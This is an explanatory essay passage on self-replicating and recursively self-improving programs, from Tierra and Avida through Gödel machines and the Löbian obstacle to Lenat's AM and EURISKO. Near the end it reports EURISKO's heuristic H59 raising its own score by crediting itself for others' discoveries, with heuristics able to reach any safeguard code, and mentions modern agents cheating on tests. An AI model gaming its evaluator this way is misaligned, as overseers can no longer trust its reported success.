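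The advantage of random search depends on tuning how the new byte values are chosen. When the researchers mutated one byte in a hundred at a time and chose the new values evenly from all 256, finding a replicator took about 440 million tries. With the best-tuned choice of values, it took about 990,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, although a replicator still needs it to spread. John Koza had also found self-copying Lisp programs by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

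These results are evidence against a general law that self-reproduction requires high complexity. A minimal copying routine in BFF takes four bytes, whereas von Neumann guessed that a self-reproducing machine needs millions of parts. But BFF provides an instruction for copying a byte and a processor to run it, so it has the problem von Neumann identified of starting with parts that are too capable. The experiments don't show how large a replicator has to be when it must build its own machinery.

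Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a much simpler language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then, depending on the result, may jump to another part of the program. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of it. Replicators they inserted by hand often took over, but none arose spontaneously in billions of executions.

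Some arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If all 25 bytes had to have exact values, a random string of that length would be right about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Other replicators of similar length presumably exist, so the real odds are better, but every additional byte that must be exactly right makes the search 256 times longer. The first replicator can therefore arise by chance if the minimum complexity is small, but if it is large, somebody probably has to build the replicator, or something simpler has to lead up to it.

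### The longest description that selection can maintain

A program that can reproduce also has an upper limit on its length, because copying errors can occur in more places in a longer description. The German chemist Manfred Eigen introduced this limit, the error threshold, in 1971.

Suppose that a description has L symbols, and that the copying process gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is then (1 − u)ᴸ. Suppose also that the fittest type leaves σ times as many offspring as its average competitor. It can hold its place only if it still has the advantage when we count its perfect copies alone:

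σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − u) is almost equal to u when u is small, gives

L < ln(σ) / u

With σ = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. A description of 2,000 symbols is safe because about 13.5% of its copies are perfect and it has ten times as many offspring as a competitor, which gives 1.35 perfect copies for each of the competitor's offspring. At 3,000 symbols, only 5% of copies are perfect, which gives 0.5 perfect copies for each of the competitor's offspring, so the type's share relative to its competitors halves each generation.

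Longer descriptions can still arise, but they do not last. Selection can preserve information only below the threshold, as *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) explains, and above it the population loses what it had accumulated. The limit responds very differently to the two quantities:

| Advantage σ | Error rate u | Longest description |
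|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | about 2,300 symbols |
| 100 | 0.001 | about 4,600 symbols |
| 10 | 0.0001 | about 23,000 symbols |

Cutting the copying error rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, while making the fittest type ten times fitter only doubles it. By the same formula, if σ were 10, the 145,000-cell description in Pesavento's version of von Neumann's machine would have to be copied with fewer than about one error per 63,000 cells.

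The threshold also creates a puzzle about early life, which *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes. Before enzymes existed to correct copying errors, the error rate was high, so descriptions had to be short. But only a fairly long description can specify such an enzyme. Without proofreading, error rates of one in 100 to one in 1,000 limit a description to roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols, according to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026). Proofreading reduces the error rate but uses energy.

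One way out is to improve in stages. If a crude proofreader fits within the present limit, it raises the limit enough to allow a longer description with a better proofreader. This would be recursive self-improvement in a fairly strict sense, because each improvement makes further improvements possible. Tierra's programs cannot do this because the system sets the rate at which their bits flip.

Two of Ray's communities may have died because they crossed something like the error threshold. Both died shortly after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. At Tierra's usual rates, a program of that length would have about 0.3 to 1.4 errors per copy. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted", because hardly any program that long could produce accurate offspring.

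According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), the formula holds only when one type has an advantage and all the others are equally fit. If many symbols can change without doing harm, selection can maintain a longer description than the formula allows.

### Why artificial evolution levels off

The error threshold cannot explain most of the plateaus. Programs of 22 to 30 instructions are far shorter than any limit that Tierra's error rate would impose, and they still stopped improving. Taylor reports that every run of Tierra eventually produced only neutral new variants, which did no better or worse than the old ones. He found the same general pattern across the field, a burst of activity followed by no further qualitative change.

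Taylor attributes much of this to the design of these worlds. Tierra's programs can search for, read and run each other's code, which makes parasites possible but allows few other kinds of interaction. The simulated processor that interprets the programs cannot evolve, so no better way of encoding a complex program can appear. A Tierran program always remains a string of code with one processor, whereas living things have changed their basic structure several times, for example when single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies. The environment is mostly empty space, so once the programs have adapted to it and to each other, they have little left to adapt to.

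The alternative explanation is that the experiments have been too small. Ray's longest early run executed 2.86 billion instructions, enough for about 3.5 million births at the ancestor's speed. That is fewer than the number of bacteria in a drop of culture. Taylor notes that most populations had a few thousand members at most and accepts that scale probably matters, but he doubts that it is the whole explanation. His argument about fixed interpreters seems right, since more time would not let a program change something the system does not allow it to change. But the argument does not show that the programs had exhausted what the existing rules permit.

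Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Richer ecology.** John Holland's Echo and Larry Yaeger's Polyworld added resources, fighting and mating. The organisms still chose from a fixed list of actions.
- **Realistic physics.** Karl Sims evolved the bodies and movements of virtual creatures in a simulated three-dimensional world.
- **Moving targets.** Sims also made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, so that an improvement in one made the task harder for the other. Taylor ranks the results among the most impressive in the field, but Sims had chosen the contest.
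- **No set goal.** Others let creatures reproduce in physical worlds without an explicit measure of success. The computing cost kept populations to a couple of hundred, and the results were modest.

More recently, some researchers have replaced random mutations with changes that a language model proposes.

The experiments with random code have at least produced more than one round of improvement. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, the first replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method. Replicators that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory later replaced them. But the researchers list as an open question how much complexity such systems can produce.

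### Measuring open-ended evolution

Sayama and Nehaniv describe open-ended evolution as a process that generates new forms indefinitely, with increasingly complex behaviour, and does not settle at an optimum. This is hard to measure because new forms are easy to count but may not be significant. One Tierra run of 2.56 billion instructions produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, but random drift would produce new lengths even if none were better than the old ones.

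In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed correcting for this by recording how long each variant persists and comparing the result with a "shadow" run in which programs are copied and deleted without selection. Variants that last much longer than they would by chance are probably useful. If such variants keep appearing, the system is still adapting, though not necessarily towards greater complexity.

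Agüera y Arcas and colleagues introduced a different measure, "high-order entropy". It is the average information per byte, calculated only from how often each byte value occurs, minus the average size per byte after the best possible compression, which they approximate with an ordinary compression program. Random bytes score about zero because they do not compress. If copies of one 64-byte program with no repeated bytes fill the memory, the 64 values occur equally often, which gives 6 bits per byte, but the whole memory compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. The measure is therefore good at detecting a takeover by replicators, but it cannot show that evolution is still going on, because a memory full of identical programs also scores high.

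No such measure could prove that improvement is unbounded, because every run is finite. These systems do support the claim about reproduction, and Tierra and Avida also support the claim about improvement. Tierra also tests acceleration on a small scale. A program that copies itself in 146 steps can go through more than five generations in the time the ancestor needed for one, so the same amount of computing allows more evolutionary trials. The programs still got stuck at 22 to 30 instructions, because extra trials help little when no reachable mutation is an improvement.

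## Machines proved to produce stronger successors

The programs in Tierra and Avida found improvements by trial and error, and nobody could know in advance whether they would find any. In "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964), John Myhill used mathematical logic to describe machines whose every successor is certain to be better, without mutation or selection. The paper was apparently the first published work to connect self-reproducing machines with the theory of computability. Case's *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* summarises Myhill's machines as ones that evolve "with each generation a better automatic theorem prover".

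### A line of theorem provers

A theorem-proving machine works from a theory, which is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since one can code proofs as numbers, the claim that T₀ is consistent is itself a statement about numbers, written Con(T₀). Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Adding Con(T₀) to T₀ as a new axiom therefore gives a stronger theory, and one can repeat the step:

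T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)

T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

T₃ = T₂ + Con(T₂), and so on.

If the first machine has T₀ and a rule for building a copy of itself with the next axiom added, the copy has T₁ and the same rule. Each copy can prove everything its parent can and at least one thing its parent can't.

A new axiom of this sort also gives the successor far shorter proofs of some old theorems, as Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971. For example, there is a theorem that has a proof of some length n in T₁ but no proof shorter than 2ⁿ in T₀. The same holds if we replace 2ⁿ with any other function that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows.

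Yet one short program, written at the start, can list everything these generations will ever prove. In round k it writes out the axioms of T₀ up to Tₖ, goes through the first k strings of symbols, and prints the conclusion of every string that is a valid proof in one of those theories. Every theorem of every generation eventually appears on the list.

Whether this is unbounded improvement depends on the measure. The number of added axioms grows without limit, but what the machines can prove stays below a fixed level. Let T_ω be the theory that combines all the finite generations. If the axioms of T₀ are true, T_ω is consistent, so Con(T_ω) is a true statement that no machine in the line ever proves. One could add Con(T_ω) as an axiom and continue from there, but someone would have to supply a new rule, because under the original rule each machine adds only the consistency of its own theory.

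Alan Turing had already studied such longer lines in 1939. He proved that if a statement says all numbers have some property, and a computer can check the property for each number separately, then some theory just past T_ω proves the statement if it is true. Going past T_ω requires a program that describes the whole infinite list of theories, and many different programs describe the same list. Turing chose a program with the statement built into it, so nobody can tell that it describes the right list without already knowing that the statement is true. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used stronger axioms to extend the result to every true statement of arithmetic, with the same limitation. The right descriptions have to come from somewhere else, like the drawings for the lathe.

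The improvement is also narrow. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a fairly natural statement about colouring sets of numbers that is true but not provable in Peano arithmetic. None of the Myhill-style successors T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on can prove it either.

Other lines of machines do not improve at all. Case showed in 1974 that one can design machines whose descendants return to the original type after any chosen number of generations. One can also design a line in which every machine has the same computing abilities and the last one is sterile. In all these constructions, the designer decides in advance how the line will develop.

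### Twenty bits from a million generations

The program that lists all the theorems is an example of a general limit. Write K(x) for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose that p is a closed, deterministic program, which means that it receives nothing from outside and never relies on chance. It builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. The following recipe then reproduces the nth successor exactly: run p, follow the line of successors, and stop at number n. The recipe consists of p, the number n and a few fixed instructions, so

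K(nth successor) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. For a million that is about 20 bits, and for a billion about 30. A million generations of self-rewriting can therefore add roughly 20 bits and a small overhead to the description, which is about as much as two or three letters of ordinary text.

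Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reports a similar proof by Matthew Mahoney for programs that improve with respect to a goal. Mahoney's definition requires each program to write a successor that scores higher than it does. Yampolskiy takes the result to mean that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. But the definition is easy to meet. If the goal is to produce large numbers, a program that counts upwards in steps of k can meet it by writing a successor that counts in steps of k + 1. Such a sequence can go on forever without learning anything, so its programs can be expected to have short descriptions.

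If complication meant description length, there would be no complexity barrier, because no machine, whatever its size, could build anything more complicated than itself, apart from the few bits needed to specify n.

### How short rules produce skill

Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean what an automaton can do, not the length of its description. A system can gain a great deal of ability while its shortest description barely grows. Charles Bennett's "logical depth", proposed in 1988, is closer to von Neumann's idea. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, so an object with a short description can still be deep if it takes a long time to compute.

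AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, is a good example. It started with the rules of the board game Go and a neural network with random settings. The network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to explore about 1,600 lines of play, and this search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own.
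2. The program adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose, and its predictions come closer to the actual results.
3. The better network guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat a much stronger predecessor by 89 games to 11.

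The trained network contains tens of millions of numbers, but it has a short description. Anyone with the training program, the starting value of its random-number generator and the number of training steps could in principle reproduce all of them, as long as the computers ran identically. So training added almost nothing to the description length, but it turned a player that moved at random into one that no human could beat. The bound limits how much new information a closed system can contain, which is different from how well the system can perform.

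Yampolskiy offers another argument against self-improvement that fails for a similar reason. If a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, he argues, the rewriting was part of how the original program solved the problem. The original program could therefore solve it all along, which is a contradiction. By this reasoning, AlphaGo Zero's randomly initialized network could already beat Lee Sedol, because it would be able to after three days of training. One can define "can solve" that way, but that definition ignores the time and computing a solution takes, which self-improvement is supposed to reduce.

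AlphaGo Zero is still a limited case of self-improvement, because the network improved while the learning method, the search and the rules of Go stayed fixed. The evaluator was the final score of each game, which is exact and takes almost no computation. Few other fields have such an evaluator. Progress slowed as training went on, and it cannot go beyond perfect play. Self-play also tests a program only against opponents like itself. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that usually beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on similar methods, although amateurs could easily beat that opponent.

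### Random and environmental input

A system that receives input can escape the bound, because the recipe for its nth successor must also include the input. If each generation copies 1,000 new random bits into its successor, the description grows by about 1,000 bits each time, or about a billion bits after a million generations.

That growth is worth little by itself, for the same reason that a warehouse of loose bolts is not a complicated machine. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that a computer that can toss coins cannot reliably calculate any particular function that an ordinary computer can't. Random changes can help search through possible designs, but an evaluator has to pick out the good ones.

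Random input may not need to be truly random. Experiments such as Avida get their "random" mutations from a formula with a starting value, so each run is a closed, deterministic program. Every population that evolved EQU did so despite being subject to the description-length bound.

Input from the environment can give a program information about the world that it could not compute on its own. A program without such input could work out excellent Go strategy from the rules, but never the height of a particular mountain. Self-improvement by computation alone therefore seems most plausible in mathematics, games and programming, where the rules determine what counts as a right answer. In an experimental science, a system would also need measurements.

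### The Gödel machine

Myhill's machines follow a fixed rule for improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which searches for ways to improve itself and adopts a change only after proving that it is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes it as a computer that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. The hardware, the clock and the incoming data are outside its control.

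The machine starts with a program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its environment and its utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

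The machine makes the rewrite only when it has found such a proof.

The machine must prove that rewriting now yields more than continuing to search. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left, earns one unit of reward an hour, and finds a rewrite that would take 10 hours to carry out and double its earnings. Suppose also that any rewrite would delete the proof searcher, so the machine can make only one. Rewriting now would yield 990 × 2 = 1,980 units, compared with 1,000 if the machine never changes. But if the searcher would find a rewrite five hours later that also takes 10 hours and triples earnings, waiting would yield 5 + 985 × 3 = 2,960. Rewriting now would then yield less than waiting, so a machine with true axioms could not prove that it yields more.

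This is why Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the inequality already accounts for every alternative that the searcher would find later, so a valid proof shows that waiting would not have been better. The proof must also cover the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second evaluator to check changes to the first, a third to check changes to the second, and so on.

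"Optimal" here means only that the machine never makes a rewrite when it would do better to wait. The theorem does not guarantee any rewrite, since a Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps its first program forever and still satisfies it. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough. A consistent theory can prove false statements, so the axioms must also be true of the actual hardware and environment.

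The Gödel machine is impractical because finding proofs takes too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all possible proof-finding programs and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. A program of 100 bits gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰. If that program would find the proof in one second when run alone, the searcher would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber proved that this search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor is too large for practical use. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) groups the Gödel machine with impractical brute-force methods. A better initial searcher would help, but it would still have to prove things about an environment that nobody can describe completely. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use tests instead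 of proofs.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with unlimited time, a machine that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if a theory can prove "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true", it can already prove S. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true. If it could, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this theory, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

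Suppose a machine uses T₅ from the series above and acts only when T₅ proves an action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same policy with the same theory. The machine can't predict which proofs the successor will find, so it needs to show that any action T₅ proves safe really is safe, but T₅ can't show this about itself.

But T₅ has Con(T₄) as an axiom. If "safe" means that nothing ever goes wrong, and a computer could check this moment by moment, then a consistent theory never proves a false claim of safety. A machine that uses T₅ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on.

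Myhill's machines build logically stronger successors by following a rule, but none of them can prove that its successor is consistent. A machine that requires such a proof can only build logically weaker successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. It resembles the limit von Neumann described for simple machines, but it applies to even the most complicated ones.

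The simplest reply is to start with a strong enough theory. A machine with T₁₀₀₀ can have 1,000 generations of approved successors, and the loss of logical strength may hardly matter, because ordinary engineering needs very little of it. A machine may also be able to avoid the problem for some changes by proving only that the new program makes exactly the same decisions as the old one, but faster. It then need not prove that those decisions are good.

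Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within an arbitrarily small error. No computer can carry out their construction exactly. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published "Logical induction", a method that a computer can run, though it is far too slow to use. The method comes to treat its own future judgements as reliable in a similar way.

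I. J. Good did not mention proof in his argument for an intelligence explosion, and the most convincing reply to the Löbian obstacle is that self-improvement doesn't require it. Engineers trust a new tool because they have tested it and understand roughly how it works. A machine that accepts such evidence about its successors avoids the obstacle, but the risk of error builds up over generations. If each generation has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault over 1,000 generations is about 63%.

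Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, a machine must press a button at some point, but no day is better than another. Each day it reasons that its future self will press the button, so it can wait. As a result, it never presses the button.

### A threshold of introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply von Neumann's threshold to present-day AI. They suggest that an AI system can keep improving itself once its capacity to model itself reaches a certain level, which they call the introspection threshold. Below that level, they suggest, its attempts at self-improvement stall or make it worse. By introspection they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change, not conscious experience.

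Their starting point is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which says that for any method of rewriting programs that a computer can carry out, at least one program behaves exactly as its rewritten version does. A programmer can therefore include the instruction "get a copy of my own code" in any program, and the program can carry it out without anyone supplying the code. Case compares this to a program looking in a mirror. Self-printing programs are the simplest example, and in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss proves the theorem by writing out small programs of this kind.

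Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to define a program that repeatedly obtains its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of itself. The step limit guarantees that the simulation ends.

Read literally, the equation for this program describes one that behaves the same way before and after the modification, which is the opposite of what a self-improver needs. A small change to the argument fixes this, so the intended program does exist. The literal reading also implies that for any fixed method of rewriting programs, there is some program whose results the method cannot change, although it might make the program faster, so no single method can improve the results of every program.

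Zhang and colleagues then prove two main theorems. The first is a sufficiency theorem. It establishes that a series of modifications can turn a program of this kind into any other program, with each intermediate version still working. The modifications can even replace the part of the program that makes them. The program first stores the new part as inactive data, then transfers control to it, and finally overwrites the old part.

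The sufficiency proof shows that the program can reach any other program, but not that it improves. It uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that counts through all possible strings of symbols until it produces the target. For a target of 1,000 bits, this could take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ generations. This is roughly what the description-length bound predicts, since a closed program can get 1,000 new bits only from the number of its generations. The proof also chooses the evaluator and the modifier to suit the target. A given program already contains its own evaluator and modifier, so it follows only one path, which may never come near the target. The theorem therefore shows that the architecture does not rule out any target if somebody is free to choose how the program searches.

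Zhang and colleagues call self-modification "complete" if a system can make any change to any part of itself and keep this ability afterwards, and "directed" if the system works out the changes itself. In their second theorem, they argue that any finite system capable of complete, directed self-modification without receiving its code from outside must have a body, a description of the whole body, and a mechanism that reads the description. They reason that such a system must be able to output its entire code, since it could make an "edit" that changes nothing. But no finite text can contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must reconstruct its code from a separate description, as von Neumann's automaton does.

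They also show that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. This limit is mild, because a self-improving system can ignore the programs it cannot judge, as long as it can recognise enough good ones.

To find out where current language models stand, Zhang and colleagues reviewed published experiments instead of running their own. They judged four abilities:

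| Ability | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Knowing what it can and cannot do | Partial |
| Predicting its own behaviour | Weak |
| Detecting its own errors | Unreliable |
| Modifying itself to improve | Shallow, and soon levels off |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning incomplete, unreliable fragments of self-knowledge. The evidence they review on self-prediction is mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it, which suggests that it had some private access to itself. Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues add that a deployed model is not known to have access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that these would not fit into the text it can process at one time.

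The conclusion is reasonable by their definition, but the standard is extremely high. People can't completely describe their own brains either, so they too have only quasi-introspection. Some of the evidence that self-improvement soon levels off comes from studies from 2023 and 2024 and has little bearing on newer models. An agent with access to the file that stores its weights could read and change them piece by piece, so the file's size makes this difficult in practice but not impossible in principle.

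### Whether improvement needs a complete self-description

The necessity theorem applies only to complete, directed self-modification in a closed system. Most known examples of improvement fall outside it. Evolution works through blind mutations. Organisms carry a description in their DNA, but they don't use it to plan better offspring. Scientists have improved their instruments, mathematics and methods for centuries without a description of their own brains.

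Zhang and colleagues recognise two exceptions to their theorem and treat both as ways of remaining below the threshold. One is a system that gets its code from outside, which they consider not fully autonomous. The other is blind mutation, which they equate with von Neumann's degenerative range. Equating the two seems wrong, because von Neumann used random mutations to explain how machines above the minimum could give rise to more complicated ones, as Zhang and colleagues themselves describe earlier in their paper. In Avida, blind mutation and selection produced a function that the ancestor did not have.

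Even for directed changes, the argument depends on how a system edits itself. A system that must write out its whole successor needs access to all of its code, but a program can also change one instruction in the computer's memory without rewriting the rest. Tierra's programs avoid the argument in another way, by copying themselves directly from memory without a separate description. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the computer is then supplying the code from outside, but that objection would exclude nearly all ordinary software.

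The best argument for their view is that a part a system cannot change may eventually hold back all the others. Taylor made a similar point about the fixed processors in artificial evolution. This is a good reason to expect a system that can change everything to have an advantage in the long run. It doesn't show that a system with fixed parts must stop improving early, or that it needs to describe itself completely before it can start. AlphaGo Zero became better than every human player without ever changing its search or learning method.

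## AM and EURISKO, two early programs that extended themselves

In the 1970s and early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two programs that bear on whether a program can improve how it learns. AM searched for new ideas in mathematics until it stopped finding good ones. Lenat then built EURISKO, which could change the rules that guided its search.

### How AM explored mathematics

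According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), AM started with about 100 incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and about 250 heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but isn't guaranteed to. For example, if ten times as many objects fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting.

AM kept an agenda, a list of small tasks ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. It took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These heuristics could fill in a concept, create a new one or add more tasks. One task was to look for generalisations of prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be so useful.

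Steps like these took AM from sets to numbers. Two lists are rarely identical, so AM weakened the test for equality. One of the weaker tests checked only whether two lists had the same length. If all lists of the same length count as one object, those objects behave like the whole numbers. From there AM reached multiplication, then divisors, and then the numbers with unusually few divisors, which include the primes.

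In one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of well-known concepts. It also arrived at known theorems, such as that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It checked these theorems on examples but could not prove them. Very little of this was new to mathematicians. AM defined the numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six, but Lenat later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

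As AM ran, the definitions of its new concepts grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of its changes produced anything useful. By then it had hundreds of new concepts, but only the heuristics Lenat had written at the start. He therefore thought AM had stalled because it could not find heuristics suited to its new subjects.

### How EURISKO changed a heuristic

EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept. The journalist George Johnson compared a EURISKO concept to a box with slots for information. A heuristic's slots recorded its conditions, actions, creator and "worth", a number from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with its results. Because heuristics were concepts too, they could work on each other as well as on other concepts.

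Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983) follows one heuristic, H12, through a change:

1. H12 had worked well many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a record like that, so EURISKO added the task of generalising H12 to its agenda.
2. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a fuller test for whether it really was. The conditions in H12's quick test were joined by AND. EURISKO replaced the AND with OR and saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′.
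3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the full test no more often, and it was no faster.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another was never to change the main connective in any slot.
5. Most of these prohibitions were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of one other.

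This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the surviving rules changed how EURISKO produced later rules, giving it a way to avoid one kind of bad edit.

In mathematics, EURISKO began with about 200 concepts. After about 500 hours it had evaluated another 1,000 and rated 200 of them interesting, and human inspectors later agreed. These 200 included 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it. EURISKO derived this after finding that multiplying numbers is fast but listing all the factorisations of a number is slow. Lenat regretted that it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He gave no figures on whether the new heuristics sped up later discoveries, so the improvement can't be called accelerating.

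EURISKO could also edit its own code, with mixed results. The programming language Lisp has two tests for equality, the fast but strict EQ and the slower, more general EQUAL. EURISKO tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, which unexpectedly made EQUAL faster and exposed a fault in that version of Lisp. It then went through its own code swapping one test for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few helped. Its edits to the code that controlled the whole program always produced bugs, which Lenat blamed partly on EURISKO's poor grasp of programming.

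### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron version, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered EURISKO's fleets in the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 and won both. Before the 1981 tournament, nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen anyone play it.

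EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, each lasting from two to 30 minutes, and compared the winner with the loser. It wrote several possible rules that would have favoured the winning design and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that followed one and broke the others, and made them fight. Over dozens of simulations, it also lowered its estimate of the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them.

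Lenat had supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to most competitors' fleets. The fleet that won in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank five of the enemy's 20. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

Many of the discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. It also found that a tiny, agile ship could be impossible to hit, so a losing fleet could leave it in front while the other ships withdrew for repairs. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who surrendered without fighting.

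The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. But most of EURISKO's general heuristics about the game still held. One was to choose nearly extreme solutions, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. EURISKO used this heuristic to design a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Its improvement at designing fleets therefore carried over to somewhat different rules, though not to real naval design.

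Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and maintained that neither could have won alone. The program produced all the innovative designs. But Lenat and his colleagues had entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. After roughly every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat also deleted heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he liked, which comes to about 100 inspections over the 1,300 hours the program ran. He was part of the evaluator, along with the battle simulator and EURISKO's own scores, and nobody knows how far EURISKO would have got without him.

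### The heuristic that took credit for others' work

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see why it was so successful. It turned out that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The evaluator did not check the list, so H59's worth rose.

This kind of fault was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it. Some modern AI agents similarly gain credit by cheating on tests.

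H59 is a good reason to doubt that a system improves best when it can change everything about itself. A fixed part may hold back improvement, as Taylor argued about artificial evolution, but if a system can edit the record of its own success, a rising score may not show that it has improved. But protecting the code also kept EURISKO from improving that part of its evaluator.

### The role of notation

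Lenat eventually changed his explanation of why AM had stalled. He set out the new one in the EURISKO paper and developed it with John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They argued that the way a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it can discover.

AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. In simplified form, the definition of a set of sets was

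```lisp
(and (is-set s) (every-element s is-set))
```

AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout:

```lisp
(and (is-list s) (every-element s is-list))
```

This defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematical logic, so it can express many mathematical ideas as short programs. A small change to one of these programs often gave another meaningful idea. AM was really searching among small Lisp programs, and Lenat admitted that this made its success look "much more like a fluke".

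AM depended on short definitions. When they reached half a page, there were far too many possible changes for it to find the useful ones by chance. For the same reason, random code produces short replicators but not long ones.

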